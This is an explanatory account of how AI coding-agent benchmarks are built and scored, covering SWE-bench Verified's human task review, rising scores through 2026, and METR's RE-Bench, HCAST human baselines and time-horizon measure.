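A patch that differs from the gold patch can often pass the tests, because most tests check what a program does and not how its code looks. In a Matplotlib task, a user wanted two settings to accept 0 and 1 in place of "false" and "true". Claude 2 added 0 and 1 as special cases. The gold patch is more general and also removes an outdated warning. Both patches pass all 40 tests and do what the user asked for.

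The Astropy task shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose an agent makes the reader ignore case in commands but not in "NO", which marks a missing value. The user's file now works, and the agent has arguably done everything the issue asked for, but the patch fails if the hidden test includes a lowercase "no". The issue doesn't mention missing values, so the agent would have to think of them itself.

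Tests can also be too lenient. In a task from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, a model converted some text with a standard Python function. The gold patch uses the project's own function, which covers more cases. The model's patch passed, but Jimenez and colleagues called the model "lucky" and doubted that the fix would hold up against future issues. They acknowledged that tests alone can't guarantee reliable code.

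These problems are harder to handle in SWE-bench than in ordinary development because the tests are fixed and no one reviews the code. Ordinarily, a programmer who solves an issue differently can adjust the tests to match, and a reviewer reads the code before anyone merges it.

Results from Agentless hint at how often the issue and the tests might diverge. GPT-4o wrote tests from the issue text that reproduced the problem in 213 of Lite's 300 tasks, but the gold patch passed those tests in only 94. Many of the tests were probably bad, but Xia and colleagues think another reason is that some issues don't contain enough information to determine what a correct solution must do. By their own count, this is true of 10% of Lite. The same concern led OpenAI to have programmers review the tasks in 2024. The first assumption described to reviewers in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* is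 that the issue description is specific enough.

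## 2024: Human reviewers build SWE-bench Verified

Bad tasks worried OpenAI because it used SWE-bench as one of several tests under its Preparedness Framework. At the time, the framework treated the ability to do software engineering without help as a key part of "medium" risk from autonomous models. In early August 2024, the best system on the leaderboard resolved 20% of the full suite. If many of the remaining tasks were impossible, OpenAI's models might be closer to that risk level than their scores suggested. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the SWE-bench team had programmers check the tasks, and presents a set of 500 that passed.

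### What was wrong with the tasks

OpenAI had noticed three common faults in SWE-bench. Some issues were too vague, some tests rejected correct solutions, and some environments were so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the agent did.

A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, combines a vague issue with an overly specific test. A user points out that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asks whether they have missed something. An agent has to guess whether this is a bug, and if it is, the obvious fix is to make the function use the setting. The maintainers chose to phase the setting out instead, and the hidden test checks that the function warns users about this in the maintainers' wording, including the number of the version that will drop the setting. They settled on that wording while discussing the pull request, which the agent can't see,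 so OpenAI considered the task nearly impossible.

A SymPy task that passed the review is much simpler. A user reports that a function crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result.

To make the environments more reliable, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team built a new grading program that uses containers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group could still get only 484 of the 500 tasks to work properly on its own machines. Agents had solved 11 of the other 16 in earlier runs, so most of those tasks were probably sound.

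### How the review worked

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers experienced in Python. Its own engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and every developer had to pass a test based on them. The developers then reviewed a random sample of 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench. They didn't need to know a project beforehand, but they had time to learn its code.

Three developers reviewed each task independently. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. A rating of 0 or 1 meant no problem or a minor one, while a 2 or 3 meant that OpenAI should discard the task. Reviewers could also report other serious problems, such as tests that an agent could easily pass without fixing the issue.

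For each question, OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single objection was enough to remove a task. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had issue descriptions that were too vague, and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in total.

These figures probably overstate how many SWE-bench tasks were faulty. If each reviewer independently objected to one in ten good tasks, a good task would have a $0.9^3$, or about 73%, chance of passing all three reviews, and the rule would discard about 27% of good tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was likely too strict, but preferred this to leaving bad tasks in.

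About 540 tasks passed review. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour, and filled the rest of the benchmark with a random selection of the shorter ones.

### Why the scores doubled

The Agentless pipeline with GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% in the original suite. OpenAI took this as support for its suspicion that SWE-bench had underestimated models' abilities.

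Verified has an easier mix of tasks, which would also raise the score. Reviewers estimated that 22% of the original tasks would take more than an hour, compared with only 9% of the tasks in Verified. OpenAI didn't intend this difference, which arose because long tasks failed the review more often. Its figures imply that only about 12% of long tasks passed, compared with 37% of shorter ones.

A rough calculation suggests that having fewer long tasks explains little of the rise. If Agentless had resolved none of the long tasks in the original suite, its 16% would have come entirely from the 77.8% of tasks that take less than an hour, and it would have resolved 16/0.778 = 20.6% of those. At that rate, it would score 0.91 × 20.6 = 18.7% on a suite where 91% of the tasks are that short. The effect would be smaller if Agentless had resolved some of the long tasks. The calculation leaves out any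 shift among the shorter tasks, such as from 40-minute tasks to 10-minute ones.

OpenAI therefore compared scores within each time band, averaged over several open-source scaffolds. With Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two shortest, which contain most of the tasks. This is what one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks of every length. If Verified merely had more easy tasks, scores within a band would have stayed the same, as they roughly did with SWE-bench Lite, whose creators had chosen easier tasks.

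Some of the rejected tasks were apparently solvable. If Agentless resolved 33.2% of the tasks that passed the review and 16% overall, it must have resolved about 8% of those that failed. The new containers may also have contributed to the rise in its score.

The time bands also leave out the difficulty that vagueness adds, because reviewers estimated how long a task would take if it had no faults. A clear issue and a vague one could therefore end up in the same band even though the vague one was harder. Some of that extra difficulty is unfair to an agent, but some is part of a programmer's job. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that engineers often have to work from vague requests and that some of the rejected issues might have been solvable with more context. The human screening made the grading fairer but the suite less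 like ordinary work.

### Estimated times

The time bands come from reviewers' estimates of how long an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase would need to work out and write a solution. The table combines OpenAI's counts with Brand and Denain's figures on the size of the gold patches.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
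| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| More than 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | not given |

Tasks with longer estimates tend to involve larger changes, which suggests that the bands are in roughly the right order. The number of minutes is much less certain, because the estimates don't come from timing people as they did the tasks.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, later had engineers do a few of them. According to Brand and Denain, four tasks from the shortest band, under 15 minutes, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to show how far off the labels are in general. Brand and Denain also point out that METR didn't say how well its engineers knew the code, and an engineer who is new to a project would need longer than the labelled time.

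Even perfectly accurate labels would be imprecise, because a 16-minute task and a 59-minute task get the same label. More than half of the suite has that label. The labels can show that an agent does worse on long tasks than on short ones, but not whether its success rate starts to fall at 20 minutes or at 50. Only 45 tasks are at the long end, where the most capable agents should differ most, and the top band has no upper limit.

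A measured attempt also shows whether the person succeeds, which an estimate can't do. The labels are estimates for an engineer who can find the solution, but OpenAI expected that a typical engineer would fail some of the tasks. Verified therefore has no human success rate to compare with an agent's score, unlike WebArena and GAIA. Researchers have still used its labels to estimate how long a task agents can handle, and compared the result with estimates based on measured times.

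### What the 500 tasks contain

The review did not broaden the suite. Django's share grew from 37% of the original tasks to nearly half of Verified, so an agent could score close to 50% by resolving only the Django tasks. Brand and Denain found that the five largest repositories supply more than 80% of the tasks and the five smallest only about 8%. Three of the twelve repositories, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, together supply 95 tasks, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

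Most of the tasks are small repairs. An Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as restructuring of existing code. Raykar (2025) notes that half of the gold patches change no more than about four lines. Some issues suggest a fix, which other researchers have called a leak. Brand and Denain disagree, since people who report bugs to open-source projects often propose solutions.

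The tasks are also old. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and none is more recent than 2023. OpenAI warned in the 2024 announcement that large models had probably been trained on the tasks, because the code and discussions were public. The human review did not address this problem, since the reviewers were judging whether each task was fair.

### From 33% to 97%

Developers soon moved to the new set. Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard by 18 September 2025 and 79 on the Lite leaderboard, where the newest entry was almost three months old. The median score on Verified was 46.6%.

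The following table traces the high scores. Some of the later figures come from There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published results, and a comparison of models in the trade magazine *R&D World* (2026). The last two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from Vals AI, which tests other developers' models.

| Date | System | Resolved | Source |
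|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| By June 2025 | Claude 3.7 with a custom scaffold | 70.2% | Brand and Denain |
| September 2025 | Best leaderboard entry | 76.8% | Martinez and Franch |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | There's An AI For That |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | There's An AI For That |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | R&D World |
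| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Anthropic |
| By September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 with mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% | Vals AI |

The scores come from different scaffolds, so the rise isn't due to better models alone. Without the custom scaffold, Claude 3.7 scored 62.3%, about 8 points lower. The gap was much larger for DeepSeek R1-0528. Its developer reported 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold, while Epoch AI measured 33% with its own set-up. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it improved its scaffold and environments and changed its token limits.

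Top scores on Verified stayed just above 80% for a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both tested in February 2026, scored 80.8% and 80.6%, slightly below the record from November. Also in February, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, and it stopped reporting Verified scores after an audit found faulty tests and signs of contamination. Within five months, other developers' models had passed 95%.

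Claude Opus 5's 97.0% appears to be the highest published score. The next two models on Vals AI's list, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 96.4% and 96.2%, so all three are within four tasks of each other. Vals AI considers the suite saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Anthropic also left it out of its more recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which covers three other SWE-bench suites.

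Scores this high are hard to reconcile with Brand and Denain's 2025 findings. They examined 40 of the tasks that the five best systems had all failed, and judged 14 of them invalid because of unclear issues or overly strict tests. From this they estimated that 5 to 10% of the suite was faulty. If agents couldn't pass faulty tasks, scores should have levelled off between 90 and 95%. Brand and Denain applied a deliberately strict standard, so some of the tasks they judged invalid may have been solvable. Alternatively, agents may pass some tests using information that isn't in the issue or the code.

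## 2024–2025: RE-Bench and HCAST time people on the agents' tasks

The time labels in SWE-bench Verified came from programmers who had read the tasks but hadn't done them. METR, the non-profit that timed engineers on a few of those tasks, built two suites that time people on the same tasks as the agents. RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven long problems in machine-learning research. HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, followed in 2025 with many more tasks, most of them much shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines the two suites and explains how METR collected the times.

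A *human baseline* is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person. METR uses the successful baselines to give each task a *human time*, its measure of how long the task is. For tasks with no successful baselines, the human time is an estimate.

### RE-Bench: seven problems with an eight-hour limit

| Task | Goal | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a training script run faster without changing what it does | Running time |
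| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program for a graphics chip that computes running totals | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with scrambled word representations | Prediction error |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best size and training length for a model, using only runs with less than a fiftieth of its computation | Error of the resulting model and of the prediction |
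| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation | Prediction error |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot | Win rate against two other versions, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Build a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 problems solved |

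In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan interviews Rein, the METR researcher who led the work on HCAST. Rein's example of a hard task is Fix Embedding, which gives participants a language model to repair. The model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, and these lists are in the wrong order. Participants can retrain the model or analyse it to work out how the lists were shuffled. Some intuition for how such models work inside helps with either approach.

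None of the seven tasks has a natural end. A fast script, for example, can nearly always be made a little faster. METR therefore gave people eight hours to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues count an agent's attempt as a success if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. This standard is fairly demanding, because half of those people missed it too if their scores were spread evenly around the average. They were also allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the standard further.

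RE-Bench thus measures what people achieve in a given time, not how long they need. It can show whether an agent matches a day of expert work, but it can't show which of the seven tasks is hardest, because all count as eight hours long. Agents have since caught up with the human average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, using figures from METR's records, lists success rates of 19% for OpenAI's o3, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6.

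### HCAST: tasks from one minute to thirty hours

HCAST tasks have a definite goal, so a person can finish one and stop the clock. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These examples show the range of both suites:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a mistake in the input files of a program that simulates molecules |
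| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files |
| 8 hours | Speed up a Python program that tests trading strategies by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, aiming for a thirtyfold gain without losing any functions |

The 56-minute task would be much quicker if the instructions listed the conversion rules. Instead, a person has to guess a rule from the examples, write code for it, see where the output is wrong and guess again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task should be a single piece of work that is hard to divide. A thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Debugging a complicated system is a better example, because each repair exposes another problem, which may make sense only to someone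 who remembers the earlier ones.

An HCAST task consists of instructions, starting files and a scoring program. The instructions range from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. The scoring program returns a number between 0 and 1, and where partial scores are possible, METR sets a target score that counts as success. An agent can do every task by typing commands alone. The 97 tasks fall into 46 families of similar problems. One family, for example, includes making a three-by-three crossword and a five-by-five one.

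Most HCAST tasks are meant to require skills that an employer would pay for, at a level that someone with a few years of experience can manage. METR didn't try to make the tasks as hard as possible. Some other benchmarks keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which makes the models look weak next to people. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private to reduce contamination.

Kwa and colleagues list several ways the tasks are simpler than real work. A program must be able to score the result, which leaves less room for judgement. Nobody has to coordinate with anyone else, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because METR would have to pay for many more human attempts to time a task that one slip could ruin.

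### How a human baseline works

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Credentials weren't essential, however. According to METR's recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, METR judged applicants' skill by their results on a paid sample task.

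A contractor who takes on the data-conversion task works in the same computing environment as an agent, generally with the same instructions and tools. She can search the internet but can't use a language model. The clock stops when she takes a break. The system records her screen and microphone so METR can check for cheating. The scoring program grades the script she submits. If the script reaches the target score, which is the same for agents, her attempt is a success and her working time counts towards the task's human time.

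The contractors earned $100 an hour plus bonuses. For each hour that a task took people on average, everyone who succeeded received an extra $50, and the fastest of them received another $100. The bonuses encouraged people to work quickly, but also to abandon a task that was going badly and start one with better prospects.

METR collected 558 baselines for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of them successful. It had to estimate the time for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, using similar tasks or informal trial runs by people testing the task. The other tasks average between three and four successful baselines each. Rein thought the HCAST baselines had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly a few hundred thousand, though creating the tasks had cost more.

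The human times include more than problem-solving. METR staff watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Across the tasks, people spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. A language model has usually memorised such details, so part of the human time goes to work the agent doesn't have to do.

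### Averages and failed attempts

People's times for the same task can differ by a large factor. METR combines the successful times with the geometric mean, which multiplies all $n$ times together and takes the $n$th root:

$$\left(t_1 \times t_2 \times \cdots \times t_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose three people succeed after 60, 90 and 240 minutes. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 390/3 = 130 minutes. The geometric mean is the cube root of 60 × 90 × 240, or about 109 minutes. It is lower because the slowest person has less influence on it. The geometric mean works with ratios, so a person who takes twice as long as usual cancels out one who takes half as long.

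The geometric mean suits the data because the baseline times are roughly log-normal, so their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted agents' success better than the arithmetic mean. According to METR, the arithmetic mean would make the human times about 25% longer.

Failed attempts are a harder problem. Suppose two more people work on the same task for 300 minutes each and fail. METR counts only successes, so the human time stays at 109 minutes. Even if both had succeeded at the moment they stopped, the geometric mean of all five times would be 163 minutes.

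Medical researchers handle this with survival analysis, which they use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It treats each failure as a time of more than 300 minutes. If the times are log-normal, the estimate for the five people is about 215 minutes, almost twice METR's figure. Also, when only successes are counted, a task that three out of five people solve gets the same human time as one that three out of three solve in the same times.

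METR leaves failures out mainly because many of them had little to do with the task. Some contractors didn't know a tool that the task depended on. Others got bored or gave up because the bonuses made another task more attractive. If the two people in the example failed for such reasons, their 300 minutes are weak evidence of how long a suitable person would need. Rein points out that a success is clearer evidence, since it proves that somebody can do the task in that time. He adds that using the failures properly would take more attempts per task, and each attempt costs money.

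These are good reasons to distrust a failure, but the remaining times are still biased. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. When they analysed the contractors' results with the method they use for agents, the contractors' success rate fell to 50% at tasks of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, again because of the bonuses.

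Filan raised a different objection in his interview with Rein. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, so a measure based on successful people's times would rate them as equally long, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave this kind of difficulty out. Other benchmarks already test rare knowledge, and models do very well on them, correctly answering doctoral-level science questions and International Mathematical Olympiad problems. When the interview took place in September 2025, the same models often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein hopes that the time an expert needs more closely reflects the number of steps in a task, though he calls this speculative and says that counting the steps directly has been difficult.

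### What timing adds to a success rate

Most people have some idea of what an hour's work is, so learning that an agent completes most one-hour tasks and few eight-hour ones gives them a sense of how much work it can take on, which a resolve rate of 60% does not. Human times also allow cost comparisons. Kwa and colleagues assumed a wage of $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer, and found that more than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. Readers can easily mistake the human time for the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter when the agent succeeds.

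Human times also rank the tasks without using the models' results, whereas AgentBench's overall score depends on which models took part. A task that takes people an hour stays a one-hour task when a better model appears. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the ranking also indicates how hard the tasks are for agents.

With so few baselines per task, the ranking is only approximate. In the example of 60, 90 and 240 minutes, the human time would have been 73 minutes instead of 109 if the slowest person hadn't taken part. The data-conversion task is almost certainly longer than the nine-minute repair, but a 70-minute task and a 110-minute task might well change places if METR hired other people. METR replies that it needs the times for a broad picture. Random errors in them had very little effect on its estimate of how fast agents improve, because the tasks differ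 in length by a factor of about 10,000.

More human baselines wouldn't help where people and agents find different things difficult. In one HCAST task, they search a folder of research papers for the answer to a question about "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues made a harder version by giving the files meaningless names, replacing the folder names with random numbers and no longer saying which report to look in. In this single example, people took 53 minutes on average instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the paper was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the report's name, it searched more broadly.

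The times also put very different tasks on one scale, which covers a far wider range than the bands of SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues combined HCAST and RE-Bench with 66 questions that METR employees answered in 1 to 30 seconds, such as which of four files is a shell script. The longest HCAST task takes 30 hours. The scale can therefore include both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could only continue a text, and an agent from 2025.

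The scale is much less reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for testing the strongest agents. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. Rein explains that long baselines cost more, need people with rarer skills and fail more often.

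### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues made six tasks from five recent issues in one of METR's own code repositories, splitting one issue in two. The maintainers, who knew the code, had already resolved the issues as part of their work. Contractors who had never seen the code attempted four of the six tasks, and maintainers then graded the results as they would a colleague's pull request. A grade of 1 meant they could merge the change as it was, 0.75 that it had small blemishes, and 0.25 that it needed minor corrections first.

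| Change | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error that stops a script from saving a chart | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Second half of the divided issue (the contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

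The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. The figure of 5 is probably too low, because the contractor's change in that case still wasn't ready to merge after 113 minutes.

The ratios differ a great deal, but in each case the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer. Perhaps it takes an hour or more to learn one's way around the code, however small the change is. If so, the ratio should shrink on longer tasks. METR's trials with SWE-bench Verified fit this explanation. Newcomers mostly exceeded the labelled times on the shortest tasks, but two tasks labelled as taking one to four hours took them two to three hours, within the labelled range. All this rests on a handful of attempts, so the exact numbers are not reliable.

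HCAST tasks need little background, so the gap should be smaller there than in METR's own repository. The contractors may also have been more skilled than an average engineer, which would shorten the human times, though METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster still.

METR says on its web page about the measurements that the human times are probably too long, whereas Kwa and colleagues say that those for the hardest tasks are probably too short. Both can be true. An expert who already knows the project would probably need less time than was recorded, while the contractors would probably need more on the hardest tasks, because their failed attempts aren't counted.

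To address the problem of context, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, rather than someone who has worked on the project for years. An agent that can do eight-hour tasks therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Some evidence suggests that a newcomer's time is also the better measure of how hard a task is for agents. Kwa and colleagues gave the six tasks to agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The contractors' times predicted the agents' performance reasonably well, while the maintainers' times predicted it poorly. For example, agents failed in all of about 30 attempts to add comments to ten files, a task that took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half.

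However, the agents and the contractors struggled for different reasons. Some contractors had to ask what a particular tool was or refresh their memory of a statistical method. The models had this knowledge but had trouble keeping track of a large codebase. An agent that got better at this could overtake the contractors on tasks with large codebases, and the contractors' times would then predict its results less well.

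Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, describes the choice of whose time to measure and how to average it as a judgement call, and estimates that other reasonable conventions could change the results by a factor of more than 1.25. He considers it most important to apply the same convention throughout. This keeps comparisons between agents valid on METR's own tasks, but not comparisons with a suite such as SWE-bench Verified, whose labels assume an engineer who already knows the code. METR used its consistent set of times to express each agent's results as a length of task, which it calls the time horizon.

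## 2025: Human times become a measure called the time horizon

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks, and less often on longer ones. METR announced the measure in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. By then, their results included OpenAI's o3.

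### From runs to a curve

METR based the measure on 170 tasks from HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), the set of questions that take people only seconds. Kwa and colleagues tested 12 models that were among the best when they came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in 2025, and four slightly weaker ones. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Most of the models used the same simple scaffold, which let them run Python code and type commands. GPT-2 couldn't hold enough text to use the scaffold, so the researchers gave it a zero on all the longer tasks, on which the much stronger GPT-3 also scored zero.

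A run counts as a success if it reaches the target score on an HCAST task or the human average on a RE-Bench task, and as a failure otherwise. When the researchers instead used the scores themselves, which include partial credit on some tasks, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from a little under an hour to nearly two hours. They preferred the thresholds because averaging a score of 0.5 is usually easier than matching human performance in half of all runs.

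An agent that can make one crossword can probably make another. To keep large task families from dominating the result, METR gives each task in a family of $n$ tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A family of nine crosswords therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

The researchers then fit a curve to each agent's results, using this formula:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

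- $p$ is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task.
- $t$ is the human time of that task.
- $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- $\beta$ is the slope, which describes how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A program fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the known human times and run outcomes. If a task's human time equals $h$, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so the predicted chance of success is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. The logarithms make the step from one hour to two count as much as the step from one minute to two. Their base affects only the units of $\beta$, which is the slope per doubling of human time if the base is 2.

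Kwa and colleagues adapted the formula from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate both students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. METR's version estimates only the agents' ability, because it uses the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as the measure of difficulty.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 15-minute task is three halvings below the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is 3. The predicted success rate is $\sigma(0.6 \times 3) = 1/(1+e^{-1.8})$, or about 86%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the predicted rate is $\sigma(0.6 \times -2) = \sigma(-1.2)$, or about 23%.

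| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

This agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It completes about two-thirds of its attempts at tasks that take a person an hour, and almost a quarter of its attempts at tasks that take a person a full working day.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. $\sigma(x)$ equals 80% when $x$ is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. Dividing by the slope gives 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 halvings, so the agent's 80% horizon is 120 minutes halved 2.31 times. This is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the slope were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be about 54 minutes.

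The example is close to a real model, GPT-5 from August 2025. METR measured its time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

### The results in 2025

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Success rate on HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0% (assumed) |
| GPT-4 (a later version) | November 2023 | 9 minutes | 30% |
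| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 46% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 54% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | 65% |

Between the GPT-4 version and o3, the success rate on HCAST roughly doubled, while the horizon grew about thirteenfold.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on this scale means exponential growth. The *doubling time*, the period in which the horizon doubles, was 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), equivalent to 3.4-fold growth each year. The horizons at the two ends of the table give roughly the same rate. They rise from 2 seconds to 110 minutes in a little over six years, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings at 193 days each.

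The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. In 2025, therefore, even models that sometimes completed tasks of several hours were reliable only on much shorter ones. METR's March announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that the best models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks of under 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about 4 hours.

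The researchers read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. Repeating an action that had already failed, as GPT-3.5 did with the bathroom cabinet in AgentBench, accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 version's 31 failures and 2 of o1's 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting work without checking it, compared with a quarter for GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, whose failures came from harder tasks because it had solved many of the easier ones.

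METR also extended the trend line to predict when the first model would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. It chose that target partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. Its central estimate was mid-2029, though 2027 was more likely if growth continued at the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025. Neither forecast accounts for a change in the trend or for differences between the tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the larger sources of uncertainty.

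### Why the trend is firmer than any one model's figure

The confidence intervals come from a *bootstrap*, a method that estimates how much a result might have changed if the researchers had collected different data. A program draws a random sample of the task families, in which some appear several times and others not at all. It then does the same with the tasks in each chosen family and the runs of each chosen task, and recalculates all the horizons and the trend. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

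The program samples at three levels because the runs aren't independent. Eight attempts at one crossword provide less information about an agent than one attempt at each of eight unrelated tasks. If the program sampled from all the runs as a single pool, the intervals would be too narrow.

The intervals around single models' time horizons are wide. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote in notes for METR in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. It therefore makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous record. The intervals do seem reliable, since most of the new figures fell within the old intervals when METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks that month.

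The doubling time is more certain because the errors tend to affect all the models in the same direction. If METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for language models, every horizon would be too long. But if every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the line on the chart would be higher but just as steep, so the doubling time would stay the same.

Forecasts are also less sensitive to errors in the horizons than to errors in the doubling time. If all the horizons were ten times too long, the leading models would be 3.3 doublings further from any target, a delay of a little under two years. In one of Kwa and colleagues' calculations, a one-month horizon was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, beyond o1. Halving o1's horizon would add about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

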